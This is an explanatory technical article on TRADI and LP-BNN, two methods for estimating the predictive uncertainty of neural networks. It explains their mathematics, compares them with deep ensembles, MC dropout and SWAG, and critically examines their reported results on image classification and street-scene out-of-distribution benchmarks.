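# TRADI and LP-BNN: Franchi and Bursuc's two methods for estimating the uncertainty of neural networks

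## The problem: networks that are confident when they are wrong

TRADI and LP-BNN are methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. Five researchers in France developed both: Gianni Franchi, Andrei Bursuc, Emanuel Aldea, Séverine Dubuisson and Isabelle Bloch. Franchi is first author of both papers. Bursuc worked at valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo, which helps explain why so many of the tests use street scenes.

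Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues released the earlier method, *TRADI*, as a preprint in 2019 and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in August 2020. They introduced LP-BNN, short for latent-posterior Bayesian neural network, in a 2020 preprint, *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification*. The peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title in IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence in April 2024.

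Ordinary training produces one set of weights, the trainable numbers of the network, and so one prediction per input. The two methods each produce many slightly different networks from a single training run, and a prediction is less trustworthy when those networks disagree. TRADI gets them by following every weight during training with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. LP-BNN learns a small hidden distribution and generates part of each layer's weights from it.

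### What a softmax score measures

A classifier computes one raw score z for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

People usually call the largest of these numbers the network's confidence. But the formula only compares the known classes with one another, and doesn't measure whether the input resembles the training data.

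A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel of an image a class, such as road, building or tree. Suppose a plastic bag lies on the road, and the training images contained no plastic bags. The network must still divide a total probability of one among its classes. If the bag's texture raises the score for "rock", the output is "rock", possibly with high probability. Franchi and colleagues use this example to motivate TRADI.

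Scaling up the raw scores raises the probability of the top class. With three classes and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.79. If the scores are five times larger, it gets 0.9999. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that in a very common type of network, the scores grow with distance from the training data almost everywhere, so the top probability approaches one. High confidence is therefore not evidence that an input resembles the training data. The result does not prove that a network will be confident about any particular image, such as one of a plastic bag, because pixel values have limits and an image can only be so far from the training data.

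Overconfidence also affects familiar inputs. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an older 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper network's confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. This is partly because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues found that rescaling the raw scores by one fitted number often corrects the problem. However, they assumed that test images come from the same source as the training images, which isn't true of the plastic bag.

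*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes a fatal crash in May 2016 in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. If such a system had a usable warning that its prediction might be wrong, the car could rely on other sensors or brake.

Researchers reproduce the situation by withholding objects from training. The task, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is to distinguish inputs or pixels unlike the training data from familiar ones. For one TRADI test, Franchi and colleagues removed the labels of pedestrians, bicycles and cars from CamVid, a set of street scenes. The objects stayed in the training images, so they were less unfamiliar than entirely new objects would be. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced two larger benchmarks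 that both papers use. StreetHazards contains simulated streets, with strange objects inserted into the test images only. BDD-Anomaly contains real driving photographs, with motorcycles and trains as the unfamiliar classes.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise in the data, for example from a blurred edge or a poor sensor, and collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises because many settings of the model's weights fit the training data but may give different answers on a new input. More training data could reduce it.

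Kendall and Gal mapped aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty over images of street scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty was high far from the camera and along the boundaries of objects, where even a perfect model could not determine which side of an edge a pixel belongs to. Epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one image the network failed to segment a footpath, and only epistemic uncertainty increased there. Kendall and Gal point out that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data, which is why TRADI and LP-BNN need to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

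Kendall and Gal note, however, that very large training sets remove most epistemic uncertainty, which makes modelling the noise more useful. This applies only to the kinds of scene the data cover, since a million more photographs without plastic bags would not reduce a network's uncertainty about what a plastic bag is.

### Averaging over many networks

Bayesian statistics offers a direct way to express that many weight settings are plausible. Write θ for all the weights and D for the training data. The posterior P(θ|D) is the probability distribution over weights once the training data are taken into account. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) predicts the class y of an input x by averaging over every possible setting, each counted according to its posterior probability:

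P(y|x,D) = ∫ P(y|x,θ) P(θ|D) dθ

No one can compute this integral for a real network. In practice one draws J settings θ_1, …, θ_J from the posterior and takes the plain mean of their predictions:

P(y|x,D) ≈ (1/J) Σ_j P(y|x,θ_j)

Suppose three sampled networks give the class "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pixel. The average is 0.5, and the standard deviation of about 0.33 shows disagreement between the models, which is epistemic uncertainty. Someone who had trained only the first network would have seen 0.9 and missed this disagreement. If all three networks give 0.5 for another pixel, the average is the same, but the uncertainty is aleatoric because the predictions match and the pixel itself is ambiguous.

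The average alone does not distinguish these two cases. In the experiments in both papers, Franchi and colleagues use the softmax score of the averaged prediction as the confidence, so disagreement affects the confidence only to the extent that it lowers that score.

### Why the posterior needs an approximation

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as P(θ|D) = P(D|θ) P(θ) / P(D), where P(θ) is the prior, the distribution over weights that we choose before training. The numerator is easy to evaluate for any one θ, but P(D) requires a sum over all possible weight settings, and one of the segmentation networks in the LP-BNN tests has about 30 million weights.

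Sampling methods can avoid computing P(D), but they can take a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which yields exact posterior samples if it runs for long enough. They used 512 specialised processors for a fairly small 20-layer image network, and a single sample could take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The resulting networks beat both networks trained in the standard way and deep ensembles on ordinary test data, and did well at OOD detection, but they generalised surprisingly badly to shifted data. Even a near-exact posterior therefore does not guarantee good behaviour in new conditions.

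Variational inference replaces the sampling problem with an optimisation problem. One picks a simple family of distributions q(θ) and adjusts its parameters until q lies as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide. Minimising it amounts to minimising

KL(q(θ) ‖ P(θ)) − E_q[log P(D|θ)]

in which P(D) no longer appears. The left-hand term keeps q near the prior, and the right-hand term rewards weights that explain the data. In the version by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight gets its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each training step draws random noise ε, sets the weight to μ + σε, computes the loss and updates μ and σ by gradient descent. The number of trainable parameters doubles.

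Giving each weight its own distribution means treating the weights as independent, which is called the mean-field assumption. Researchers make this assumption because a full table of how 30 million weights vary together would need about 450 trillion entries.

Treating weights as independent can make the approximate posterior too narrow. Suppose the data determine only the sum of two weights, w_1 + w_2 = 1. The pairs (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) all fit, so the posterior is a long, thin ridge along which w_2 falls as w_1 rises. A distribution with correlations can represent this ridge, but if the weights are independent, any wide spread in w_1 produces pairs that do not fit the data. Variational inference penalises such pairs heavily, so it shrinks the spread of both weights.

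Researchers dispute how much this hurts real networks. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that when a mean-field network has one hidden layer, the variance of its output on certain lines between two points cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the end points. If the network's uncertainty is low at two clusters of data, it must be nearly as low in the gap between them, where near-exact inference gives clearly higher uncertainty. Foong and colleagues also proved that two hidden layers remove this limit in principle, but in their small experiments, deeper networks still had similar faults after training.

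Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue instead that stacking layers restores some of what the independence assumption removes. When three layers of independent weights are multiplied together, the entries of the product can all be correlated. In large convolutional networks, they found no significant difference between a diagonal method and one that models correlations. In a later test in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a three-layer mean-field network showed raised uncertainty in the gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave.

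So treating weights as independent provably limits shallow networks, but it is doubtful that it limits deep ones, such as those used for segmentation. This weakens part of the case for LP-BNN, since Franchi and colleagues present correlations between the weights of a layer as a main reason for the method. Experiments are needed to test whether the method improves predictions.

### The two rivals: deep ensembles and MC dropout

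Two simpler methods set the standard that TRADI and LP-BNN have to meet. Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed as an alternative to BNNs, work as follows:

1. Choose a number of networks J (they recommend five) and give each its own random starting weights.
2. Train every network separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time.
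3. At test time, run the input through all J networks and average their probabilities.

The networks in the ensemble differ mainly because training from different random starting points leads to different solutions. Training each network on a different resample of the data made results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The method doesn't use a posterior, but Izmailov and colleagues found that its predictions were closer to those of their near-exact posterior than the predictions of standard variational inference were.

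The drawback is that computing time and memory use grow in proportion to J. On StreetHazards, Franchi and colleagues measured 1,506 seconds for one pass through the training data with a single network and 6,026 seconds with an ensemble of four. Memory use also rose fourfold, and the time to process a test image rose from 0.21 to 0.84 seconds.

MC dropout, from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, needs only one network:

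1. Train it with dropout, a common technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step.
2. Leave dropout on at test time, when standard practice would switch it off.
3. Run the same input through the network T times, with different units missing on each pass, and average the outputs.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that this amounts to a form of variational inference. Training takes no more computation than usual, and anyone who already has a network with dropout can apply the method without changing the network. But T passes take T times the computation of one. At 0.21 seconds per street image, ten passes in a row would take about two seconds, and running them in parallel saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity.

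Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argue that a posterior has to depend on the data, but users often fix the dropout rate without tuning it to the data. In the TRADI paper, Franchi and colleagues object on practical grounds that dropout helps less in convolutional layers, the main component of image networks, and that users have to add dropout layers to networks that lack them.

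### How the tests keep score

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the standard accuracy score for segmentation. For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions by the number in at least one of them, then averages over classes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so lower is better. It is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1.

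Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and lower is again better. One sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence and computes Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m. For example, if a network gets three of six predictions right at confidence 0.9 and two of four right at confidence 0.6, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. In the TRADI tests on unfamiliar objects, Franchi and colleagues pooled familiar and unfamiliar data before computing ECE. Every prediction on an unfamiliar object is then wrong by construction, so the values are not comparable with ECE on ordinary test images.

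Three further scores measure OOD detection. AUC is the chance that a random familiar example gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, and guessing gives 0.5. AUPR summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged items that belong to the target class. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the target class. Lower is better for FPR95, and higher is better for the other two.

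The choice of target class changes AUPR and FPR95 but not AUC, and the sources choose differently. In slides for the conference talk on *TRADI*, Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2020) define familiar examples as the target. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021), which also uses StreetHazards, defines anomalous pixels as the target. Both of Franchi's papers almost certainly do the same for their road-scene results, because the AUPR values they report are 13% or lower. Familiar pixels fill most of a street image, so even guessing would score far higher if they were the target.

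## How TRADI tracks the weights, and what its tests showed

Training starts from random weights, adjusts them over thousands of small steps and normally keeps only the final values. Franchi and colleagues object that this discards information from the earlier steps about other plausible values. TRADI therefore treats each weight ω as normally distributed and uses a Kalman filter to update its mean μ and variance σ² after each training step, without changing the network or the training procedure.

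### One training step

A Kalman filter repeatedly predicts a hidden quantity and then corrects the prediction with a noisy measurement. Here the hidden quantity is the mean of a weight, and the measurement is the weight's current value. Franchi and colleagues published pseudocode in the paper's supplement. For each small batch of training examples, it runs through these steps for every weight:

1. Compute the gradient g, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and take an ordinary training step: ω(t) = ω(t−1) − ηg, where η is the learning rate.
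2. Predict that the mean moves by the same amount: μ⁻ = μ(t−1) − ηg.
3. Correct the prediction towards the new weight: μ(t) = (1−Q)μ⁻ + Qω(t).
4. Predict and correct the variance in the same way. The prediction adds the squared step (ηg)² to the old variance, and the measurement is ω(t)² − μ(t)².

The gain Q, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the correction goes. It depends on the ratio of the measurement noise to the noise in the mean's movement. If that ratio is 90, for example, Q settles at 0.1 within a few dozen steps.

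Suppose a weight starts at 0.05. Its mean starts at 0, because the starting weights come from a normal distribution centred on 0. If the first training step is −0.01, the weight moves to 0.04 and the predicted mean to −0.01. With Q fixed at 0.1, the corrected mean is 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.04 = −0.005.

The supplement's measurement equation for the variance has a sign error. It contains σ² − μ² where it should have σ² + μ², the average of ω². Franchi and colleagues repeat the error in their conference slides, but the pseudocode correctly uses ω² − μ² as the measured variance. However, another line of the pseudocode subtracts the mean weight from the gradient before squaring, although a weight and a gradient are different kinds of quantity. The equations in the supplement and the slides use only the squared step, as in the list above. The measured variance is also negative whenever the weight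 is closer to zero than its mean is, and the pseudocode has no safeguard against this.

### From tracked weights to sampled networks

Means and variances alone would treat the weights as independent. For small networks, with fewer than 100 neurons per layer, Franchi and colleagues also track how every pair of weights in a layer varies together. Image networks have far too many pairs for this, so TRADI uses a formula instead, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It gives two weights a high correlation if their values are close:

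correlation(ω_k, ω_l) = exp(−(ω_k − ω_l)² / (2s²))

The width s is 1, and the tracked standard deviations supply the scale of each weight's variation.

A full table of these correlations would still be too large to store, so TRADI approximates the kernel with random features, a standard shortcut. Each weight gets a list of N cosines, cos(θ_i ω + φ_i), and all weights share the same random frequencies θ_i and offsets φ_i. Multiplying two weights' lists entry by entry, adding up the products and scaling the sum gives roughly the kernel value. Franchi and colleagues used N = 10 in all experiments. They found that larger N gave similar performance and that other kernel widths made little difference.

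To sample a network, one draws ten numbers m_1, …, m_10 from a standard normal distribution and computes every weight as

ω̃_k = μ_k + Σ_i R_ki m_i

where R_ki is the i-th cosine of weight k after scaling. For 30 million weights, R has 300 million entries, compared with the 450 trillion of a full covariance table.

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation (BatchNorm) layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using statistics collected during training. Those statistics match the trained weights, not the sampled ones, so TRADI has to recompute them for each sampled network before using it. It then runs all the sampled networks on the test input and averages their probabilities. The team used 20 networks for its tests on handwritten digits, 15 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 10 for CamVid.

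### How much of the training path survives

The following calculation uses only the published pseudocode and is not Franchi and colleagues' own. Subtracting the corrected mean from the new weight gives

ω(t) − μ(t) = (1−Q) (ω(t−1) − μ(t−1))

The gradient cancels out because the weight and the predicted mean take exactly the same step. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 1−Q, whatever the data. In the example above, the gap fell from 0.05 to 0.045. After 50 steps it is about 0.0003, and training takes many thousands of steps. So the tracked mean ends up at the final weight, which ordinary training would have kept anyway.

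In TRADI, the weight and its mean move in parallel, and they differ only by the shrinking effect of the weight's random starting value. A Kalman filter assumes that each measurement has new, independent noise. Such noise would scatter the weight around its mean at every step, and the filter could average it out.

As the gap closes, the measured variance ω² − μ² also goes to zero. The remaining variance is a sum of squared training steps in which older steps count for less. At a gain of 0.1, a step from 50 batches ago has about half a per cent of the influence of the latest one. If the latest steps all have size u, the standard deviation settles at 3u. It therefore reflects how much the weight was still moving at the end of training, and a lower final learning rate would make it smaller even if the data left the weight just as uncertain.

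The correlations are also doubtful. Weights of 0.02 and 0.07 get a correlation of about 0.999, since a difference of 0.05 is tiny compared with a kernel width of 1. Most weights in a large image network lie within a few tenths of zero, so nearly all pairs get similarly high correlations. The ten cosines are almost flat over such a narrow range, so the ten random numbers act roughly like one. As a result, every weight in a layer shifts in the same direction, by about the same multiple of its own standard deviation.

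TRADI's RBF kernel gives weights with similar values a higher correlation, but nothing in the training data supports this pattern. Two weights with similar values may have unrelated functions in the network. The kernel also can't produce negative correlations, so it couldn't represent the ridge w_1 + w_2 = 1, where one weight has to fall as the other rises. The correlations TRADI models are therefore probably not those of the posterior.

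This argument assumes plain gradient descent. With momentum or the Adam optimiser, the weight's actual step differs from −ηg, so the gap need not vanish. Under plain gradient descent, the mean converges to the final weight at any fixed positive gain, given enough steps, but a much smaller gain would make the filter average over more of the training run. The supplement does not give the noise levels that determine the gain, and the code that Franchi and colleagues link from their project page may differ from the pseudocode.

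On this reading, TRADI adds noise to the trained network's weights, with more noise for weights that were still changing. This could still be useful, because predictions that change when the weights shift slightly may well be the unreliable ones. The most informative comparison is therefore with a network whose weights receive plain random noise, and the OOD tests include such a network.

### SWAG, a related method

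Learning from the training path is better supported as a general idea than TRADI's way of doing it. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) proposed SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. SWAG continues training an already trained network at a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving among good solutions. Once per pass through the data, it updates a running average of each weight and of its square. Each weight's variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average.

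Suppose a weight is 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 at three such moments. SWAG gives it a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.024. With a gain of 0.1 and hundreds of steps between those moments, TRADI's filter would give a mean of 0.08.

SWAG also takes its correlations from the training path. It stores the last K deviations of the network's weights from their running average, and samples a network by combining random multiples of these deviations with independent noise for each weight. If one weight tended to fall when another rose during training, it also tends to be lower in samples where the other is higher. SWAG needs memory for K + 2 extra copies of the network, whereas TRADI keeps two extra numbers per weight. Both methods recompute the BatchNorm statistics after sampling.

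Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG's distribution with the posterior of a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. SWAG's distribution closely matched the posterior's shape along the directions they examined, but only around one solution. They also found that the assumptions behind earlier theory, which treats gradient descent as a way of sampling from the posterior, do not hold for deep networks, so the evidence for SWAG is mostly empirical.

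### Regression and image classification

Franchi and colleagues first compared TRADI with MC dropout and deep ensembles on a toy problem, using a single curve drawn from a known random process and a network with one hidden layer. They judged from the plots that only TRADI neither overestimated nor underestimated the uncertainty.

A broader test used nine standard regression datasets, including Boston house prices and concrete strength. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the team repeated each test on 20 splits of the data. TRADI had the lowest or joint lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of a prediction error, on all nine datasets. On NLL, which also penalises wrong estimates of uncertainty, it was best or joint best on only five. It came last on two of the others, and on the naval propulsion data it was far behind deep ensembles, at −2.83 against −5.63.

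The team nevertheless wrote that TRADI beats both rivals on both scores. The table supports this for RMSE if ties count, but not for NLL, which matters more for a method of estimating uncertainty. Many of the RMSE leads are also much smaller than the variation between splits. On concrete strength, for example, TRADI scored 5.20 and MC dropout 5.23, with standard deviations of about 0.5. The team suggested that training on both squared error and NLL contributed to TRADI's results. If so, the tracking does not fully explain them.

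For image classification, Franchi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a network with three hidden layers for MNIST and a much larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 98.19 | 0.065 | 95.27 | 0.205 |
| Deep ensembles | 98.88 | 0.035 | 95.67 | 0.173 |
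| SWAG | 98.78 | 0.041 | 96.41 | 0.110 |
| TRADI | 98.63 | 0.044 | 95.29 | 0.205 |

On MNIST, TRADI was clearly better than MC dropout and somewhat worse than the other two methods. On CIFAR-10, it was level with MC dropout, as their accuracies differed by only 0.02 points, or two images in a test set of 10,000. SWAG did better there, with an NLL a little over half of TRADI's. This is the most damaging comparison in the table because SWAG is the closest method to TRADI in approach, although part of its lead may come from averaging weights, which is known to improve accuracy by itself.

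### Unfamiliar letters and objects

The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests fit TRADI's purpose more closely. In the simplest, the team trained a network on MNIST digits, then tested it on the 10,000 MNIST test digits mixed with 19,000 images of letters from notMNIST.

The other three tests use street scenes. The CamVid test treats pedestrians, bicycles and cars as the unfamiliar classes and uses ENet, a segmentation network small enough to make training a whole ensemble practical. The StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly tests use a larger network, PSPNet.

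Franchi and colleagues compared five methods, including a single network with its ordinary softmax confidence and an ensemble made by adding Gaussian noise to the weights. Each cell in the table below shows AUC followed by FPR95, both in per cent.

| Method | MNIST and notMNIST | CamVid | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.0 / 24.6 | 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.7 / 26.9 | 86.0 / 27.7 |
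| Random noise | 94.8 / 19.2 | 76.2 / 62.6 | 57.1 / 71.0 | 86.0 / 27.7 |
| MC dropout | 91.8 / 35.6 | 75.4 / 63.2 | 69.9 / 32.0 | 85.2 / 29.3 |
| Deep ensembles | 97.2 / 9.2 | 79.7 / 55.3 | 90.0 / 25.4 | 87.0 / 25.0 |
| TRADI | 96.7 / 11.0 | 79.3 / 57.7 | 89.2 / 25.3 | 86.1 / 26.9 |

In every test, TRADI beat the single network and came second to deep ensembles on AUC. Its gain in AUC over the single network was about 90% of the deep ensembles' gain on CamVid, a little under 40% on StreetHazards, and only 10% on BDD-Anomaly, the one test with both real photographs and a large network. TRADI's results were weaker in the team's later tests with another segmentation network, DeepLabv3+.

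The random-noise ensemble was worse than TRADI in all four tests, so the way TRADI scales and correlates its noise seems to matter. On CamVid the difference was about three points of AUC. The drop to 57.1 on StreetHazards is less informative, because too much noise will ruin any network, and a smaller amount might have done much better. A fairer control, missing from the team's table, would give each weight independent noise with TRADI's own tracked variance, which would separate the effect of the variances from that of the kernel.

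MC dropout also did surprisingly badly on StreetHazards, almost 19 points below the single network. Beating it there is not much of an achievement.

AUC overstates how usable all the methods are. On StreetHazards, AUPR was 7.2% for both TRADI and deep ensembles, and 6.9% for the single network. Roughly speaking, this means that more than nine in ten of the pixels any of these methods flags as unfamiliar are false alarms.

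Franchi and colleagues put more weight on calibration, and argue from plots of the digit test that MC dropout and deep ensembles are more overconfident on letters than TRADI. The ECE values give the same ranking, at 0.407 for TRADI, 0.462 for deep ensembles and 0.494 for MC dropout, but the single network did better than all three, at 0.305. On the street scenes, TRADI had the lowest ECE of the five methods by small margins: 0.110 against 0.112 for deep ensembles on CamVid, 0.049 against 0.051 on StreetHazards, and 0.157 against 0.158 for the random-noise ensemble on BDD-Anomaly. These figures are reported without a spread over repeated training runs, so leads this small could easily be chance.

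TRADI also labelled the CamVid scenes less accurately than deep ensembles did. Its mIoU was 0.53, compared with 0.57 for deep ensembles and 0.49 for MC dropout. Franchi and colleagues accept that TRADI is less accurate than deep ensembles and present it as a compromise between computation and performance.

### What TRADI costs

TRADI takes much less time to train than deep ensembles. On StreetHazards, Franchi and colleagues report 13 hours 14 minutes for a single network, 15 hours 36 minutes for TRADI and 132 hours 19 minutes for deep ensembles, about ten times as long as the single network. On BDD-Anomaly, TRADI took 21 hours 48 minutes and deep ensembles 189 hours 40 minutes. Tracking the weights added about a fifth to the training time of these large networks. On CamVid it added over a third, but that was only 11 minutes.

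The advantage is greatest for a team that retrains often, for instance whenever new driving data arrive, because an ensemble requires retraining every member. The advantage disappears once the car is in use, because ten sampled networks need ten passes for each image, just as an ensemble of ten does.

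## How LP-BNN generates weights from a latent distribution

LP-BNN learns the correlations between weights during training, whereas TRADI takes them from a fixed formula. LP-BNN keeps this feasible by making only a small part of each layer random. The split between a large shared part and small individual parts comes from BatchEnsemble, a substitute for deep ensembles that uses less computation and memory. Wen, Tran and Ba introduced it in *BatchEnsemble* (2020).

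### BatchEnsemble: one large matrix, many small vectors

All J members of a BatchEnsemble share one weight matrix W per layer. Member j also has two vectors of its own, called fast weights: r_j, with one number per input, and s_j, with one number per output. The member's weights are

W_j = W ∘ (r_j s_jᵀ)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The weight from input a to output b is therefore W_ab × r_a × s_b. A member with r_a = 1.1 uses everything that comes from input a at 110% of the shared strength, and a member with r_a = 0.9 uses it at 90%. Members can turn whole inputs and outputs up or down, but they cannot change one weight alone.

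A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights. Four members add 4 × (512 + 512) = 4,096 fast weights, an increase of 1.6%. A deep ensemble of four would add three more copies of the layer, or 786,432 weights. The saving is smaller in narrow layers. For ResNet-32, a fairly small image network, Wen and colleagues report 10% more parameters with four members, against 300% more for an ordinary ensemble.

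Multiplying the input by r_j, applying W, and multiplying the output by s_j gives the same result as using member j's own matrix, so the four matrices don't have to be built. A graphics processor can do this for all members in a single pass if it has enough memory for J copies of the input.

During training, however, the members divide each batch, so each trains on only part of the data unless the batch grows. Franchi and colleagues could fit only four street images into a batch, which left one image per member at each step. The members also initially differ only in their fast weights, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the choice of those initial values as important for performance.

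### One LP-BNN layer, step by step

LP-BNN replaces r_j with a random vector that resembles it. The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes its input as a distribution over a few latent variables and decodes samples back. Every LP-BNN layer has its own VAE, with one encoding layer and one decoding layer. In the 512 × 512 example, member j works like this:

1. The encoder turns the 512 numbers in r_j into 32 means μ_j and 32 variances σ_j².
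2. A random draw gives 32 latent values, z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε, where ε is standard normal noise.
3. The decoder turns z_j into a new vector r̂_j of 512 numbers.
4. The layer's weights become W ∘ (r̂_j s_jᵀ).

The network repeats this in every LP-BNN layer, makes its prediction, and averages the members' probabilities. It draws new noise on every pass, both in training and in use. After training, W, s_j and the original r_j are fixed, and only r̂_j varies. One can therefore draw more than J networks from the same trained model, although the team used four.

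Franchi and colleagues' equation for the layer's computation applies s to the input and r to the output. This conflicts with their definition of r as having one number per input, and with Wen and colleagues. It is probably a notation error, but it leaves some doubt about whether the noise acts on a layer's inputs or its outputs.

If the encoder computes the means and variances directly from r_j, the VAE's encoder and decoder together have 3 × 512 × 32 = 49,152 weights, or 19% as many as the shared matrix. In a convolutional layer with 512 channels and 3 × 3 filters, there are nine times as many shared weights, so the figure falls to about 2%. A VAE that encoded the whole 512 × 512 matrix would need about 25 million weights for that layer, which is why LP-BNN needs BatchEnsemble's decomposition. Franchi and colleagues add that four r vectors per pass give the VAE more examples to learn from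 than a single matrix would.

### What each term of the loss prevents

The network and its VAEs train together on one loss. With the VAE terms written out for a single layer, it is

−Σ_i E_z[log P(y_i | x_i, z)] + (1/L) (KL(Q(z|r) ‖ P(z)) + ‖r − r̂‖²)

Here L is the number of layers, Q(z|r) is the distribution that the encoder produces, and the prior P(z) consists of independent standard normal variables.

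The likelihood term penalises sampled weights that classify the training images badly. Without it, the VAE could produce vectors that are useless for the task.

The KL divergence keeps the latent noise from vanishing. For one latent variable it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to about 4.1 if σ shrinks to 0.01 while μ stays at 0. On its own, the KL divergence would push every member's latent distribution towards a standard normal, whatever the member's r.

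The reconstruction term ‖r − r̂‖² counters this by penalising samples that are far from the trained r. Franchi and colleagues say it prevents the large random changes in the weights that often destabilise BNNs. The relative weight of the terms is uncertain because the team's poster omits the factor 1/L from the loss, which makes the KL and reconstruction terms 50 times larger in a 50-layer network.

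No term in the loss directly encourages variety in the network's weights. The r vectors are also trainable, so all members could end up with the same r, and the decoder could output this vector whatever z is. The reconstruction error would then be zero. The KL divergence could also be zero, because the encoder could output standard normal noise that has no effect on the decoder's output. LP-BNN would then lose all its randomness without any penalty. The diversity test described below suggests that training does not remove all the randomness, but the loss cannot guarantee this.

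The amount of noise may also depend on a setting that the paper does not mention. In the software library Torch-Uncertainty, the linear and convolutional versions of the layer, *LPBNNLinear* and *LPBNNConv2d*, multiply the standard deviation of the latent noise by 0.01 by default. With so little noise, repeated draws from one member would probably be nearly identical, and most of the variety would come from the trained differences between members, as in BatchEnsemble. It is unclear whether the published experiments used this factor.

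### How independent latent variables give correlated weights

The latent variables are independent of one another, but the weights made from them are not. Suppose the decoder computes two entries of r̂ as

r̂_1 = 1 + 0.2 z_1 + 0.1 z_2
r̂_2 = 1 − 0.2 z_1 + 0.1 z_2

and both latent variables have variance 1. Each entry has a variance of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Their covariance is 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.03, so the correlation is −0.6. When z_1 rises, one entry goes up and the other goes down. If z_2 had no influence, the two entries would always add up to 2, which is the kind of ridge that a mean-field distribution cannot follow and that TRADI's kernel cannot represent either.

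Franchi and colleagues call this an implicit covariance because the method never computes or stores the table of covariances. The likelihood term also shapes the covariance. Noise that makes predictions worse raises the loss, so training should push the noise towards combinations of weight changes that leave predictions on the training data intact.

LP-BNN also restricts how weights can vary together. All 512 weights from one input share the same entry of r̂, so they always grow or shrink by the same percentage. If the decoder is linear, as in the team's derivation, the noise within one member can move the layer's 262,144 weights in at most 32 independent directions. Each layer draws its own latent values, so the noise in one layer is independent of the noise in the next.

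### Is this a posterior?

LP-BNN learns a single value for each entry of W and s and for each weight of the VAE, so it represents no uncertainty about most of the network. LP-BNN's distribution is therefore not strictly a posterior over the network's weights.

The VAE in an LP-BNN layer learns from only four r vectors, which are trained as point values and change at every step, whereas an ordinary VAE learns from thousands of fixed examples, such as photographs. Q(z|r) describes latent values that suit a given r, but a posterior has to describe values that suit the training data. The data affect Q(z|r) only through the training of r and the encoder.

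LP-BNN can be read more favourably by treating z as the only unknown quantity and everything else as settings of the model. The vector r_j is then only a way to store μ_j and σ_j, and the likelihood and KL terms have the form of ordinary variational inference over 32 numbers per layer. On this reading, LP-BNN does approximate a posterior, but over z. Even this description is loose, because the reconstruction term has no place in Bayes' rule, and dividing the KL divergence by the number of layers weakens the pull towards the prior and allows narrower distributions.

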